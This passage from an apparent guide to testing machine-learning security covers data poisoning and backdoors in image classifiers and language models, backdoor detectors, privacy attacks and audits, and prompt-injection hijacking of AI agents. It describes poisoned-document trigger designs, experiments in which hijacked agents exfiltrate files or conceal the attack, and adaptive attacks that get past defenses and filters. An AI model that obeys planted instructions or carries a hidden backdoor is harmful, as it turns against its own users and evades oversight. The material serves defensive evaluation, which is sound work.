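Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability. That value is about 1.28 for a probability of 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula is based on the worst possible attack. Changing the image by an ℓ2 distance r shifts the center of the noise by r/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the leading label's position by r/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. With r = 0.64 and σ = 0.5, the shift is 1.28, so both positions reach zero and both labels have a probability of 50%. Any smaller change leaves the original label ahead.

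The tester can only estimate pA and pB from a finite number of noisy copies. A careful tester therefore uses a low estimate for pA and a high one for pB, and states the small chance that the certificate is wrong. Raising σ adds noise, which can make the images harder to recognize and lower pA, so a larger σ doesn't guarantee a larger radius.

Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose the supplier tests 1,000 photographs with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The smoothed classifier gives the right label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 430 photographs, and 560 remain correct after the strongest attacks. True robust accuracy is between 43% and 56%, apart from the small chance of an error in the certificates. Both tests must use the smoothed classifier. The certificates don't apply to the car if it runs the original network because classifying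 thousands of noisy copies would take too long.

A certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct. The classifier could label a stop sign "speed limit 50" with a certified radius of 0.64, which would mean only that changes within that radius won't alter the mistake. Each new photograph needs its own calculation, and the certificate doesn't cover a backdoor that someone planted during training.

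A certificate also doesn't cover larger changes or most other kinds of alteration. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" against certified defenses. If a certificate is mathematically valid, such an attack has to work outside its conditions, for example with a change that is larger than the certified radius but still looks natural.

On a sign that fills a 32 × 32 image, a sticker covering 5% of the area changes about 51 pixels, or 153 numbers. If it changes each number by 0.5, the ℓ2 size of the change is 0.5 × √153, or about 6.2. This is almost ten times the certified radius of 0.64, so the supplier would still have to test the classifier by attacking it with stickers.

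## Testing for poisoned training data and leaked private data

Evasion tests are run on a finished model and don't check where its training data came from. The supplier of the road-sign classifier also needs to check the data's source, because an attacker may have added images to the public collection the supplier used. Models can also leak their training data. For example, an office assistant trained on old emails could reveal their contents.

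### What poisoned data can do

An attacker who wants the classifier to fail in general can add photographs with wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues note that this kind of availability attack may require poisoning a large percentage of the training data. The supplier's ordinary accuracy test can miss the damage if the test data came from the same poisoned source. For example, operators at some industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor readings. An attacker who feeds in false readings during retraining can train the detector to treat them as normal, and a test set made from the same readings would contain the same mistake. The supplier therefore needs some test photographs that it collected and labelled itself.

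Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few inputs that the attacker chose, such as photographs of one temporary sign at roadworks. The test set is unlikely to include those photographs, so the supplier can't rely on overall accuracy to detect the attack. It has to choose some targets, poison the training data and train a model to see whether it misreads them. If the supplier trains 20 models, each with a different target sign, and 13 misread their target, the attack success rate is 65%. Some attacks affect a whole subgroup, such as every sign in one language. Calculating accuracy separately for each subgroup may expose these.

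A backdoor changes the model's answer only when a trigger is present. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* gives the example of an attacker who adds a few stop signs with yellow squares to the training data, each labelled "speed limit sign". The classifier learns to connect the yellow square with that label, so the attacker can later put a yellow square on any stop sign to trigger the error. Triggers can also be ordinary objects. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on facial recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

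### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose the supplier has 50,000 training photographs and adds 100 photographs of stop signs with yellow squares, all labelled "speed limit 50". These poisoned photographs make up about 0.2% of the data. The supplier trains one classifier with them and one without, then tests both.

| Test | Trained without poison | Trained with poison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs read correctly | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 947 of 1,000 (94.7%) |
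| Stop signs with a yellow square read as "speed limit 50" | 4 of 400 (1%) | 388 of 400 (97%) |
| Stop signs with a blue square read as "speed limit 50" | 4 of 400 (1%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, and retraining with a different random seed could easily change it by as much, so a buyer who saw only this figure would find nothing wrong. The attack success rate isn't enough on its own either, because a broken classifier that labels everything "speed limit 50" would score 100%. Together, the two numbers show that the classifier works normally unless the trigger is present.

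The classifier trained without poison provides a baseline. If it had also misread most signs with yellow squares, the cause might have been the squares covering the word "stop" rather than the poison. The blue squares show how specific the backdoor is to yellow squares. A backdoor that responds to squares of any color is easier to discover by accident.

A low attack success rate can still be dangerous. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research program, points out that an attacker with many chances may not need a reliable trigger. If 1,000 cars pass a marked sign every day and each acts on a single reading, a trigger that works 5% of the time will mislead about 50 cars a day. Weaker backdoors also need fewer poisoned examples, which may make them harder to notice.

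### Testing a training process by planting poison

The supplier could measure the attack success rate because it had poisoned the data itself and knew the trigger. This kind of test of the training process shows how many poisoned photographs an attacker would need and whether a defense raises that number. It does not show whether somebody else has already put a backdoor in a particular model.

A common defense is to remove suspicious examples before training. An early method excluded an example if adding it made the model less accurate. This would do little against the yellow squares, which barely affect accuracy. Other methods look for examples that differ from the rest, but Vassilev and colleagues report that these work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. Two such filters failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. The supplier should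 therefore design some of its planted poison to get past its own filter, as it would in an adaptive evasion test.

Another defense divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and uses the label that most of the models choose. Suppose there are 101 models, and 80 label a sign "stop" while 21 label it "speed limit 50". Each poisoned photograph that an attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. This guarantees that the attacker would have to add at least 30 photographs to reverse the result. However, each model learns from only about 1% of the data and may be less accurate.

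### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Poisoning tests often express the attacker's power as the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls. In earlier work on language models, for example, researchers assumed 0.1%. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so a fixed percentage implies that an attacker needs more documents to poison a larger model.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each size about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations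 of model size and data amount. They tried each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers, a measure that rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

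With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest model, but this didn't protect it.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The last column below shows how many documents of the same average length would make up 0.001% of the training data.

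| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in 0.001% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 71 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 1,550 |

If a developer shows that its filter keeps poison below 0.001% of the training data, that would be reassuring for the smallest model but almost worthless for the largest. The limit allows fewer poisoned documents for the smallest model than the 100 that failed, but about six times as many for the largest as the 250 that worked.

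Setting the amount of poison as a percentage can also make a test too severe. Poisoning 0.1% of the smallest model's data would take about 7,100 documents, so a defense that fails at that level might still stop an attacker who plants 250. A test report should give the number and length of the poisoned documents as well as their percentage.

The result also held for other backdoors. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. In another, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

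This matters to a company that fine-tunes its office assistant on old emails, because anyone who can email an employee can add to the training data. Sending 100 emails isn't difficult, and it doesn't get harder as the company's archive grows.

However, 250 isn't a universal threshold. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, changing how strongly the model learned from each example moved the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. When the researchers put all the poisoned ones at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed could almost erase the backdoor.

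The study also doesn't show that 250 web pages could put a harmful backdoor in a finished assistant. After the initial training, developers train language models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a simplified version of this later training, the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared from the partly trained model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. Other researchers have found that backdoors can survive later training, particularly in larger models, although they planted theirs after the initial training. Developers should therefore measure the attack success rate again after the last stage of training.

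### Inspecting a finished model

The supplier also downloaded a general image model that someone else had trained. The supplier doesn't have the training data and doesn't know whether a trigger exists, so it can't calculate an attack success rate. It can only run a detector that estimates how likely the model is to contain a backdoor.

One type of detector, weight analysis, checks the model's parameters for unusual statistical patterns. It is fast because it doesn't have to run the model on any images. The other main type, trigger inversion, searches for a pattern that would make the model give the same wrong answer on many inputs. With images, it can use the gradient to guide this search, much as an evasion attack does.

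This similarity causes false alarms, because a classifier with no backdoor may also be vulnerable to a carefully designed sticker, and a detector can wrongly flag that weakness as a planted trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that defenders can't distinguish backdoors from naturally occurring features of the data without assuming something about the attack. A clean result from a detector therefore depends on what its designers assumed about the trigger.

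### The TrojAI tests

To measure how often a detector is wrong, testers need many models that they know to be clean or poisoned. The TrojAI program created such models between 2020 and the mid-2020s. Its sponsor, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, wanted software that could detect backdoors, which the program calls "trojans", before anyone deployed a model.

NIST ran the tests, and the evaluation teams created 19,264 models for them, about half with backdoors. The models classified images, answered questions, controlled simulated robots and identified malware, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. To be included in many of the test sets, a poisoned model had to do well on both clean and triggered data. In one language model round, for example, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time.

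In each round, NIST published some models for research teams to practice on and withheld the rest. The teams packaged their detectors in containers and sent them to NIST, which ran them on its own machines without an internet connection. The teams couldn't examine the withheld models by hand, but they could submit new versions of their detectors about every 12 hours and gradually adjust them to improve their scores. In most rounds, NIST kept back another group of models to check for this kind of adjustment.

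NIST first scored the detectors with cross-entropy, the loss that many classifiers use in training. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the teams spent a lot of time making their detectors' probabilities less extreme. NIST later switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

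Even with a high-scoring detector, a buyer needs to know how common poisoned models are before deciding what to do with a flagged one. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all models are poisoned, as in TrojAI, 90% of flagged models are poisoned. If only one model in 1,000 is poisoned, fewer than 1% of flagged models are. At that rate, the supplier would need to investigate a flagged model before rejecting it.

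Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful method, especially on larger models. Weight analysis worked best on small models when the detector had clean and poisoned examples for comparison. It was also easier when NIST had fine-tuned several models from the same original, because the detector could look at what had changed, but buyers may not have the original.

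Detectors often failed on new kinds of model. Methods that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. Even within one field, detectors were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. In a round on Android malware classifiers, the best existing method the evaluators tried scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger.

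The evaluators tried the detectors on models that NIST had left out because their backdoors were too weak. On question-answering models, the detectors did almost as well as before, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. On language models, the four best detectors had all scored a perfect 1 in the official test, but their scores varied on the models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to random guessing. Each test used only 12 models, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a perfect score didn't mean that a detector would find every backdoor.

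Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. A backdoor's trigger might be a topic or the context of a conversation, so there are far too many possible triggers to search. NIST warns on the TrojAI leaderboard that scores apply only to the dataset used and don't show a detector's general quality. The supplier can use a detector to find some backdoors, but shouldn't report that a model is "free of backdoors" just because it passes.

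### Membership inference

Membership inference can do harm even though it reveals only whether a record was in the training data. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, for example, knowing that a person's record was included could reveal their diagnosis.

The simplest membership inference attack uses the model's loss on a record. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on that record. The attacker sets a threshold and guesses "member" for every record whose loss is below it. In attacks that need more computation, the attacker trains "shadow" models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more. Vassilev and colleagues list two free libraries with ready-made attacks, TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter.

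Suppose the company has 20,000 old emails and fine-tunes its assistant on a random half of them. It then runs the attack on all 20,000. The random split matters because if the company trained on last year's emails and compared them with this year's, the attack might succeed by recognizing dates and projects, even if the model hadn't memorized anything.

The company compares two attacks:

| Result | Cautious attack | Indiscriminate attack |
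|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 5,245 of 10,000 (52.45%) |
| Nonmembers flagged | 10 of 10,000 (0.1%) | 4,755 of 10,000 (47.55%) |
| Average accuracy | 52.45% | 52.45% |
| Share of flagged emails that are members | 98% | 52.45% |

Both attacks have the same average accuracy, which is barely better than random guessing. But 500 of the 510 emails that the cautious attack flagged were in the training data, so an attacker can be almost certain about them. The indiscriminate attack gives little useful information about anyone. The average doesn't reflect this difference because the cautious attack misses 9,500 members, and each miss counts as much as a false alarm.

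The company should therefore report the share of members caught at a low false alarm rate, such as 0.1%. It needs many nonmembers to measure that rate, since 0.1% of 1,000 nonmembers is one email. The 98% figure also depends on having equal numbers of members and nonmembers. If only one email in 100 were a member, about a third of the flagged emails would be members.

### Data extraction

In data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce parts of its training data. The attacker may ask the model to continue a phrase, or may have it write thousands of passages and then use membership inference to pick out those it probably memorized.

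The company can test for this by planting artificial records, called canaries, in the training data. It might add 200 fake emails, each with a different project name and a random six-digit code. After training, it gives the model each project name and asks for the code. If the model gets 12 right, it is extremely unlikely to have guessed them, because each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct.

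The 6% extraction rate applies only to those canaries and the prompt used. Real secrets may be easier to extract if they appear repeatedly in a long email thread, or harder if they resemble the surrounding text. The company should plant some canaries once and others several times, and try more than one prompt.

Output that looks private isn't always a copy of a real record. Vassilev and colleagues describe how some attacks on a classifier produce a typical image of a category without recovering any individual training image. Testers should compare the output with the training data before calling it a leak.

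### Model extraction

Model extraction targets the model instead of its training data, usually by training a copy on the model's answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that exact extraction is impossible, and that even finding a model that behaves identically is too difficult to compute in general. But a copy that is only similar may still help the attacker design stickers.

Test results should include the number of queries and how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs. The agreement rate needs a baseline, because two independently trained road-sign classifiers that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of the photographs. If the copy agrees with the original on 93%, the attack may have achieved very little. The supplier should also check whether stickers designed with the copy fool the original more often than stickers designed with an independently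 trained classifier.

Companies can limit the number of queries or block suspicious ones. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get around these measures. Some attacks use electromagnetic signals from the hardware, rather than the model's answers, to recover a simple neural network.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation, such as a trained model. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method A is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

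P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget in evasion tests. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The other number, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, adding a person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

The most widely used method for differentially private training, DP-SGD, calculates the gradient separately for each example and shrinks any gradient above a fixed size. It then adds random noise before updating the parameters. The size limit prevents any single example from changing the model much, and the noise helps hide the effect it does have.

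The guarantee directly limits membership inference. The share of members an attack identifies can't exceed e^ε times its false alarm rate, plus δ. With ε = 2, a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, no attack can be expected to identify more than about 0.74% of members.

Several conditions are easy to miss:

- The guarantee may cover one email, not one person. If an employee wrote 20 of the emails and ε is 1 for each, the basic guarantee for the employee has an ε of 20.
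- Privacy budgets add up. Two models trained on the same emails, each with ε = 1, have a combined ε of up to 2.
- Noise usually lowers accuracy, so organizations often choose a large ε. The 2020 US census release used 19.61, and e^19.61 is about 330 million. The actual protection may be much better than this worst-case figure suggests.
- Differential privacy doesn't prevent model extraction. It also may not hide facts about the data as a whole, such as the proportion of emails about layoffs.

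Differential privacy can also limit poisoning, because it limits the influence of any one record. But this protection weakens as the attacker adds records. If ε is 1 for a single document, the basic guarantee for 250 poisoned documents has an ε of 250, which is useless in practice.

### Auditing a privacy claim

A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε, but the limit holds only if the software correctly implements the algorithm in the proof. A programmer might forget to add the noise, for example. Auditors attack the trained model to find out how much it leaks.

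Suppose a developer claims ε = 2 with a negligible δ, and the cautious attack correctly identifies 5% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. The first rate is 50 times the second, so ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. Allowing for chance would lower this estimate somewhat, but the claim still looks wrong. The auditor should use a statistical method designed for many records in the same training run, because the results for those records aren't independent.

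An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't confirm one, because a better attack might catch more members. If the attack had caught only 0.2% of members, the same calculation would give a lower limit of about 0.7 for ε, but the true value could be much higher. Vassilev and colleagues report that planting unusual records, called canaries, in the training data and attacking those may give a better estimate of leakage than attacking ordinary records. They recommend audits alongside the mathematical analysis.

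Machine unlearning removes a person's data from a trained model. The exact method retrains the model without those records, either from the beginning or from an earlier saved version. This offers stronger privacy but can require a lot of computation. Approximate methods require less because they adjust the existing parameters. The company can test an approximate method by running membership inference on the deleted emails and on similar emails the model never saw. If the attack flags 5% of the deleted emails as training data but only 0.1% of the others, the model still contains traces of the deleted emails.

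## Testing language models and agents against malicious instructions

An attacker may be able to make the office assistant leak a file by sending an email with hidden instructions, without poisoning its training data. As in evasion tests, the attacker chooses the input, and a weak attack makes the system look secure. But text has no obvious counterpart to the perturbation budget ε. An email can contain anything, so testers have to describe the attacker's limits in other ways, such as the number of attempts and what the attacker learns from each one.

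### Direct and indirect attacks

In a direct prompting attack, such as a jailbreak or an attempt to extract the system prompt, the attacker is the person using the model. The attack may be a single message or a long conversation. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) describes Cisco tests in which attacks using long conversations succeeded up to 92% of the time against eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Testers should track resistance to long conversations as a separate metric, as Cisco recommends, especially for agents that work over long sessions.

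In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is somebody other than the user, such as the sender of an email. When the injection makes an agent take harmful actions, CAISI, NIST's center for evaluating AI models, calls it "agent hijacking." An injection usually makes the assistant harm its own user, unlike a jailbreak, which gives a willing user something the developer didn't want to provide.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking as a new form of an old computer security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Databases have the same problem, but programmers can avoid it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs a customer's name as a command. They can't do this with a language model, because it reads everything as one sequence of tokens. Training can make the model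 less likely to follow instructions inside emails, but can't guarantee that it never will.

Even if the assistant could perfectly separate instructions from data, employees would still want it to act on some emails. If an employee says "do what Maria asks in her message", the assistant has to follow instructions it finds in data. The right response depends on who wrote the email, what it requests and what the employee meant.

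### A test for the office assistant

The top-ranked test in the company's plan asks whether an outsider's email can make the assistant send a confidential file outside the company. The company can build it from five parts:

- **Legitimate task:** the employee asks the assistant to summarize the morning's emails.
- **Planted instruction:** one of those emails, from an outside address, tells the assistant to send the file.
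- **Forbidden action:** the file arrives at an outside address that the testers control.
- **Scoring rule:** a program searches the outgoing mail for a unique code inside the file.
- **Usefulness check:** the summary contains three facts from the genuine emails.

The mailboxes and files should be artificial, so that a successful attack harms nobody. The planted instruction should appear only where a real attacker could put it, which includes the body of an email but not the system prompt.

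The usefulness check matters because an assistant that refused to open any email would never leak anything. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes a public test framework that measures both usefulness and resistance to attack for this reason. Suppose the company runs its test 200 times:

| | File stayed inside | File left the company |
|---|---|---|
| Summary correct | 148 | 12 |
| Summary wrong or missing | 32 | 8 |

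The attack success rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The assistant completed its task in 160 runs (80%), but it did so without leaking a file in only 148 (74%). The 12 runs with a correct summary and a leaked file may be the most worrying, because the employee would have no reason to suspect anything.

Two control tests help to interpret the 10%. In the first, the company removes the planted instruction but leaves the rest of the email. If the assistant still sends the file, it is taking an unauthorized action without an attacker, and that problem needs a different response. In the second, the employee asks the assistant to send the file to the outside address. If the assistant can't, perhaps because the email tool is broken, a low attack success rate doesn't show that the assistant resisted the attack.

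The forbidden action shouldn't be obviously out of place. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an assistant checks for urgent emails, and the attack tries to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking emails as read is part of the assistant's normal work, so a rule against unusual actions wouldn't stop the attack.

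The company can run these tests in Inspect, or in Dioptra if it writes its own plugins. It can report the result under NISTAML.015 and add the closest entry from the 2026 draft's agent index.

### NIST's hijacking tests of January 2025

CAISI published its first hijacking results in January 2025. The tests used AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich developed. AgentDojo has four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across data containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

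The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which had scored among the best models in AgentDojo at resisting hijacking. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on workspace tasks they had held back.

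The model was the same in both tests, so the difference of 70 percentage points came from the attacks. A company that had run only the standard version could have reported 11% accurately and still misjudged its security. Holding back some tasks also matters, because attackers could otherwise tailor an attack to the exact tasks in the test. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the team had designed them for the workspace. This suggests attackers may not need to know much about the system they target.

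CAISI staff also spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding malicious tasks, including running an untrusted program, stealing large amounts of data and sending personalized phishing emails. NIST published the modified version as *AgentDojo-Inspect*, so two reports that mention AgentDojo may describe tests with different tasks.

### Results by task

The average success rate for five of the malicious tasks was 57%, but rates varied widely between them. The tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to carrying out a ransom attack, in which the agent had to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand money. CAISI found that downloading and running a malicious program had a high success rate and could enable many other attacks. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often but would do far more harm than sending a harmless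 email.

An average attack success rate also depends on which tasks the tester includes. Suppose attackers can get an agent to send a harmless email in 90% of attempts and to leak files in 10%. With one task of each kind, the average is 50%. Adding three more harmless-email tasks with the same success rate raises it to 74%, although the agent hasn't changed. The company should list each task's rate beside its likely harm, and treat the average as a summary of that list only.

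### Repeated attempts

Because a language model's responses vary by chance, an attacker whose email fails can send it again and may succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 15% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰). But the chance can vary from email to email even when the success rate across a test set is 15%. The table gives three possibilities for a set of 100 emails.

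| Chance that each email works | Successful after one attempt | Successful after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 work 15% of the time | 15% | 80% |
| 30 work half the time and 70 never work | 15% | 30% |
| 15 always work and 85 never work | 15% | 15% |

A test that sends each email once can't distinguish between these cases, so the company should send each one several times. Suppose an email succeeds in c of n runs. An estimate of its success rate over k attempts is

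1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. If an email works in 2 of 25 runs, the estimate for ten attempts is 65%. The company can average these estimates over all its test emails.

CAISI repeated each of its attacks on the five tasks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. About a fifth of the attacks failed every time. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, an attack would fail all 25 times in less than one in a billion cases. The agent resisted some attacks consistently, so treating every try as an independent 57% chance would have exaggerated the risk.

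These figures assume that the attacker resends the same text. A real attacker might change the email after each failure and do better. But every attempt gives the company another chance to notice the attack and block the sender. The test should use a number of attempts that an attacker could plausibly make before being blocked.

### A public competition

Competitions can show what happens when many people try different attacks. Dziemian and colleagues analyzed one run by the security company Gray Swan, with contributions from CAISI, UK AISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants hijacked every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

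These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher 81% from January 2025, because they have a different denominator. The 81% was for the strongest attack the testers had found, while the competition counted every attempt, including poor ones and early drafts. Participants could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts.

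Most attacks also counted as successful only if the agent's final answer didn't reveal the attack or the harmful action. This is realistic, since many users read only the final answer. But a company worried about leaked files should count a leak even if the agent mentions it afterward, which would give a higher attack success rate.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers would usually know less. It isn't a strict upper bound, though, because more skilled participants might have succeeded more often. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

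CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. If the company can't develop attacks for every model it is considering, it should develop them on the most resistant one. An attack's failure on a stronger model is poor evidence that the model is secure if the attack was developed on a weaker one.

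The organizers planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. New scenarios make it harder for developers to train their models on the test, but a lower score in a later round could then be due to harder scenarios instead of better security.

### DeepSeek and later evaluations

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using the leading US models. In simulated environments, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94%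 of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because it includes both rates. "12 times" alone could mean 6% against 0.5% or 96% against 8%, and a company would probably respond differently to each. The tests support the conclusion that these DeepSeek models were easier to attack than these US models. That is narrower than the US commerce secretary's claim, quoted in the release, that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

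A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it resists hijacking. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested another Chinese open-weight model with HijackEval, a private benchmark of simulated emails, calendars and documents. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model and used a separate set of practice scenarios to choose the best attack for each combination of malicious task and type of data. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

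CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models. This comparison used only one malicious task, one type of data and five runs of the search, so it is less certain than the result for public attacks. Its graph plots the success rate against the number of attacks tried, so a buyer can estimate how much effort an attacker might need.

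The software around each model affected the comparison too. CAISI tested the US models with their developers' filters and other outside safeguards turned on, as ordinary customers would use them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added safeguards. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between the products as supplied, but it can't show which model would be more resistant with identical filters.

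CAISI's newer evaluations don't always cover security. In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that tested only capabilities, such as mathematics and software engineering, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has fixed the weaknesses found in 2025.

### Attacks on a model and attacks by a model

CAISI also tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. These results often appear beside hijacking results under the heading of security, but they measure a model's skill as an attacker, not how easily someone else could hijack it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, acted as an agent and tried to break into a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average.

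The two kinds of test can require opposite settings. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI turned off the US models' outside safeguards when measuring their cyber skills, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. It turned the safeguards on to measure resistance to hijacking. If a report doesn't describe these settings, readers could assume that both results apply to the same product.

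Whether a model agrees to help with an attack is another separate question. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly described a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks in which it worked as an agent to turn software flaws into working attacks. Its refusal rate on the openly malicious requests would have been a poor guide to its behavior on the agent tasks. A skilled agent can do more damage once someone has hijacked it, so the company should consider both results when it decides which tools to give the assistant.

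### Defenses against adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defense for language models on a fixed collection of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defenses had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

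The researchers found their attacks in four ways. They used gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do, although gradients are less reliable with text because words don't change in tiny steps. They also trained a second language model to write better attacks, and repeatedly altered attacks and kept the most successful versions. In the fourth method, more than 500 people competed to find attacks. People succeeded in every scenario in which the researchers compared them with a fixed attack, which succeeded in none.

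Two of the defenses change only how the system presents text to the model. One marks the untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't merely exploited a flaw in the scoring program. They also warn that the figures for different defenses aren't necessarily comparable, because they tested each defense using the procedure from its original paper. They gave the attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defense could fail, not how much effort an attack would take. A company still needs to know how much effort is required, because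 a defense that turns a one-minute attack into a week of work may be worth having.

Filters have shown a similar weakness. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested filters that check or rewrite the output of an agent's tools before the model reads it. The filters stopped most fixed attacks. The best one, which rewrote the text to remove suspected instructions, let through a meaningful share of attacks only when a language model had up to ten rounds to revise them.

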